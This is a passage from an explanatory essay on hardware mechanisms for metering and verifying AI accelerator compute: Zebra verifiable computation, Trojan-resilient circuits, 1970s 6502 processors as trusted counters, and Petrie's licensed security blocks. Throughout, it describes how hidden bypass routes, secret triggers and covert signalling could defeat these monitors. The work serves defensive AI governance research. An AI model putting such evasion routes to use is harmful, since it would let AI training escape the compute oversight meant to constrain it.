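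Zebra is too slow to check a whole training run. The largest transform in the table runs at roughly 1.6 billion additions and multiplications a second, about 250,000 times fewer than an accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴. This overstates the gap a little, because Zebra used longer numbers and a newer trusted chip would be faster. But neural networks also need comparisons and rounded arithmetic, which take a great deal of computation to express in the form that Zebra requires.

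The trusted chip also needs secret data, prepared in advance, to form its questions. At 10,000 calculations a second, it would use up ten terabytes of this data in about a day. Preparing the data takes more work than doing the calculation, so Wahby and colleagues propose sharing the data among thousands of trusted chips. A follow-up paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), points out that the original estimates of the design's resource use leave out this preparation.

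The main limitation of such a proof is that it shows only that an answer is correct. An accelerator could multiply A and B correctly, prove it, and use its remaining circuits to train something else. In the toy meter, the secret pattern doesn't change the product, so every check would pass despite the bypass.

Wahby and colleagues also assume that the fast chip can communicate only with the trusted chip, and for a meter this isolation may be more useful than the proof. The correct answer to a declared calculation is fixed in advance, so the accelerator couldn't hide the results of other work in it. Secretly training something else would achieve little, because the trained model couldn't leave the chip except through faint signals such as deliberate delays or failures. The trusted chip could count the calculations it accepted. But someone would have to make sure the accelerator had no other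 way to communicate.

### Keeping the trigger from reaching the chip

Another approach tries to stop hidden circuits from activating, without finding them. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) describes a general way to convert a circuit into one that resists Trojans, with a numerical guarantee about how many times it will run correctly. The method combines scrambled inputs with a technique called testing amplification.

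Scrambling guards against triggers that depend on data. A small trusted circuit, the master, uses random numbers to split each input into pieces and sends them to separate untrusted chips. Each piece looks random by itself. The chips compute on their pieces, exchanging messages through the master, which combines the results. No chip would receive the toy pattern whole, and a random 64-bit piece would have a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching it.

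Testing a chip a random number of times makes it unlikely that a Trojan with a delayed trigger will activate during use. In a simplified version, the owner tests a chip a random number of times, up to a million, and then uses it 1,000 times. The Trojan's designer has to decide in advance when it should start giving wrong answers. If it starts too early, the tests will expose it, and if it starts too late, the owner will have stopped using the chip. Since the designer can't predict the number of tests, the Trojan has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting during use. If the owner uses three chips, tests each a different random number of times and accepts the majority's answer, at least two Trojans have to start during use to produce a wrong result, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million.

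The master and its source of random numbers must be trustworthy. *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, by Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, describes some number of trusted gates as necessary. The design allows for the makers of the other chips to conspire beforehand, which would defeat a simple comparison between two suppliers' chips. But the finished chips must have no way to communicate except through the master.

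This would take too much testing to be practical for an accelerator's arithmetic. With the same thousand-to-one ratio, a month of training could require up to 83 years of tests. It is more practical for the root of trust. A chip that signed a report every hour would produce about 44,000 signatures in five years, and 44 million test signatures would take 12 hours at 1,000 a second. The master would also have to control the chip's power and clock, so that a Trojan couldn't distinguish the tests from five years of use.

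### Processors from the 1970s

Nuclear inspectors also need small devices that two parties who distrust each other can both trust. An inspector may want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, while the warhead's owner wants to keep its design secret. A device could meet both needs by measuring the radiation, comparing it with a reference, and displaying only "pass" or "fail". But the owner will worry that the device secretly records the measurements, and the inspector will worry that it passes everything.

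Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II, and described it in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). The 6502 has fewer than 5,000 transistors, and its parts are large enough to examine with an ordinary optical microscope. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs. Its age also helps, because nobody designing a cheap processor in 1975 would have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later. Wahby and colleagues similarly suggest that their trusted chip could be an existing processor from before Trojans became a concern.

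A meter could use such a processor because counting takes very little computing. The 6502 typically runs at one megahertz, so it couldn't count a billion matrix operations a second directly. Twenty simple circuits in a row, each passing on every other pulse, would reduce the rate to about 1,000 a second. Those circuits would need a newer, faster manufacturing process, but they would all be identical and easy to inspect. The processor might take several minutes to sign a report, which would be fast enough for hourly reports.

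Building an accelerator this way would be impractical. The 6502 has no multiplication instruction, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers in software takes about 100 clock cycles. Matching one accelerator's 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications a second would take 20 billion 6502s.

New copies of the 6502 would be just as easy to inspect, but their makers would know what they were for. A verifier who wanted original 1970s chips would need enough for a data centre, perhaps one per rack, and would have to check them for forgeries. An old processor, like a monitoring die, would also count only the signals that the accelerator's designer allowed to reach it.

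### Thousands of small blocks

Petrie's security blocks are small too, but he would spread thousands of them through the accelerator instead of putting one trusted part at its edge. A block might control a switch that sends data left or right according to the first digit of the data's address. The switch would stop working if the block's usage allowance ran out.

Each licence permits a set number of operations, much like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. The issuing authority therefore knows the maximum number of operations the blocks can have allowed, without needing a signed report from the chip.

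This arrangement strongly resists tampering after manufacture. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of defeating each of 10,000 blocks would have only about a 2 in 10⁴⁴ chance of defeating them all. Petrie adds that the finest features of modern accelerators are too small for most common circuit-editing tools.

Those odds don't apply to the designer, who could include one data route that bypassed the blocks. The chip would then run without a licence even though every block worked perfectly. A verifier could withhold licences and check whether the chip stopped, which would reveal a route left open by mistake but not one that opened only for a secret 64-bit pattern.

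The blocks might also share a flaw. Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography and checks each licence against 10,000 secret bits stored in the block. The verifier could supply the RTL for some of the blocks, but the accelerator's designer would still decide where to put them and what to connect to them.

The designer would therefore have to show that every path on the die passes through working blocks. With an interlock, an auditor can concentrate on the connections at the edge of the accelerator, but the interlock doesn't count the arithmetic inside. Petrie's design puts the controls next to the arithmetic, but the auditor has to trace paths across the entire layout. A designer could make the tracing easier by sending all results through a few controlled connections, but a later attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.
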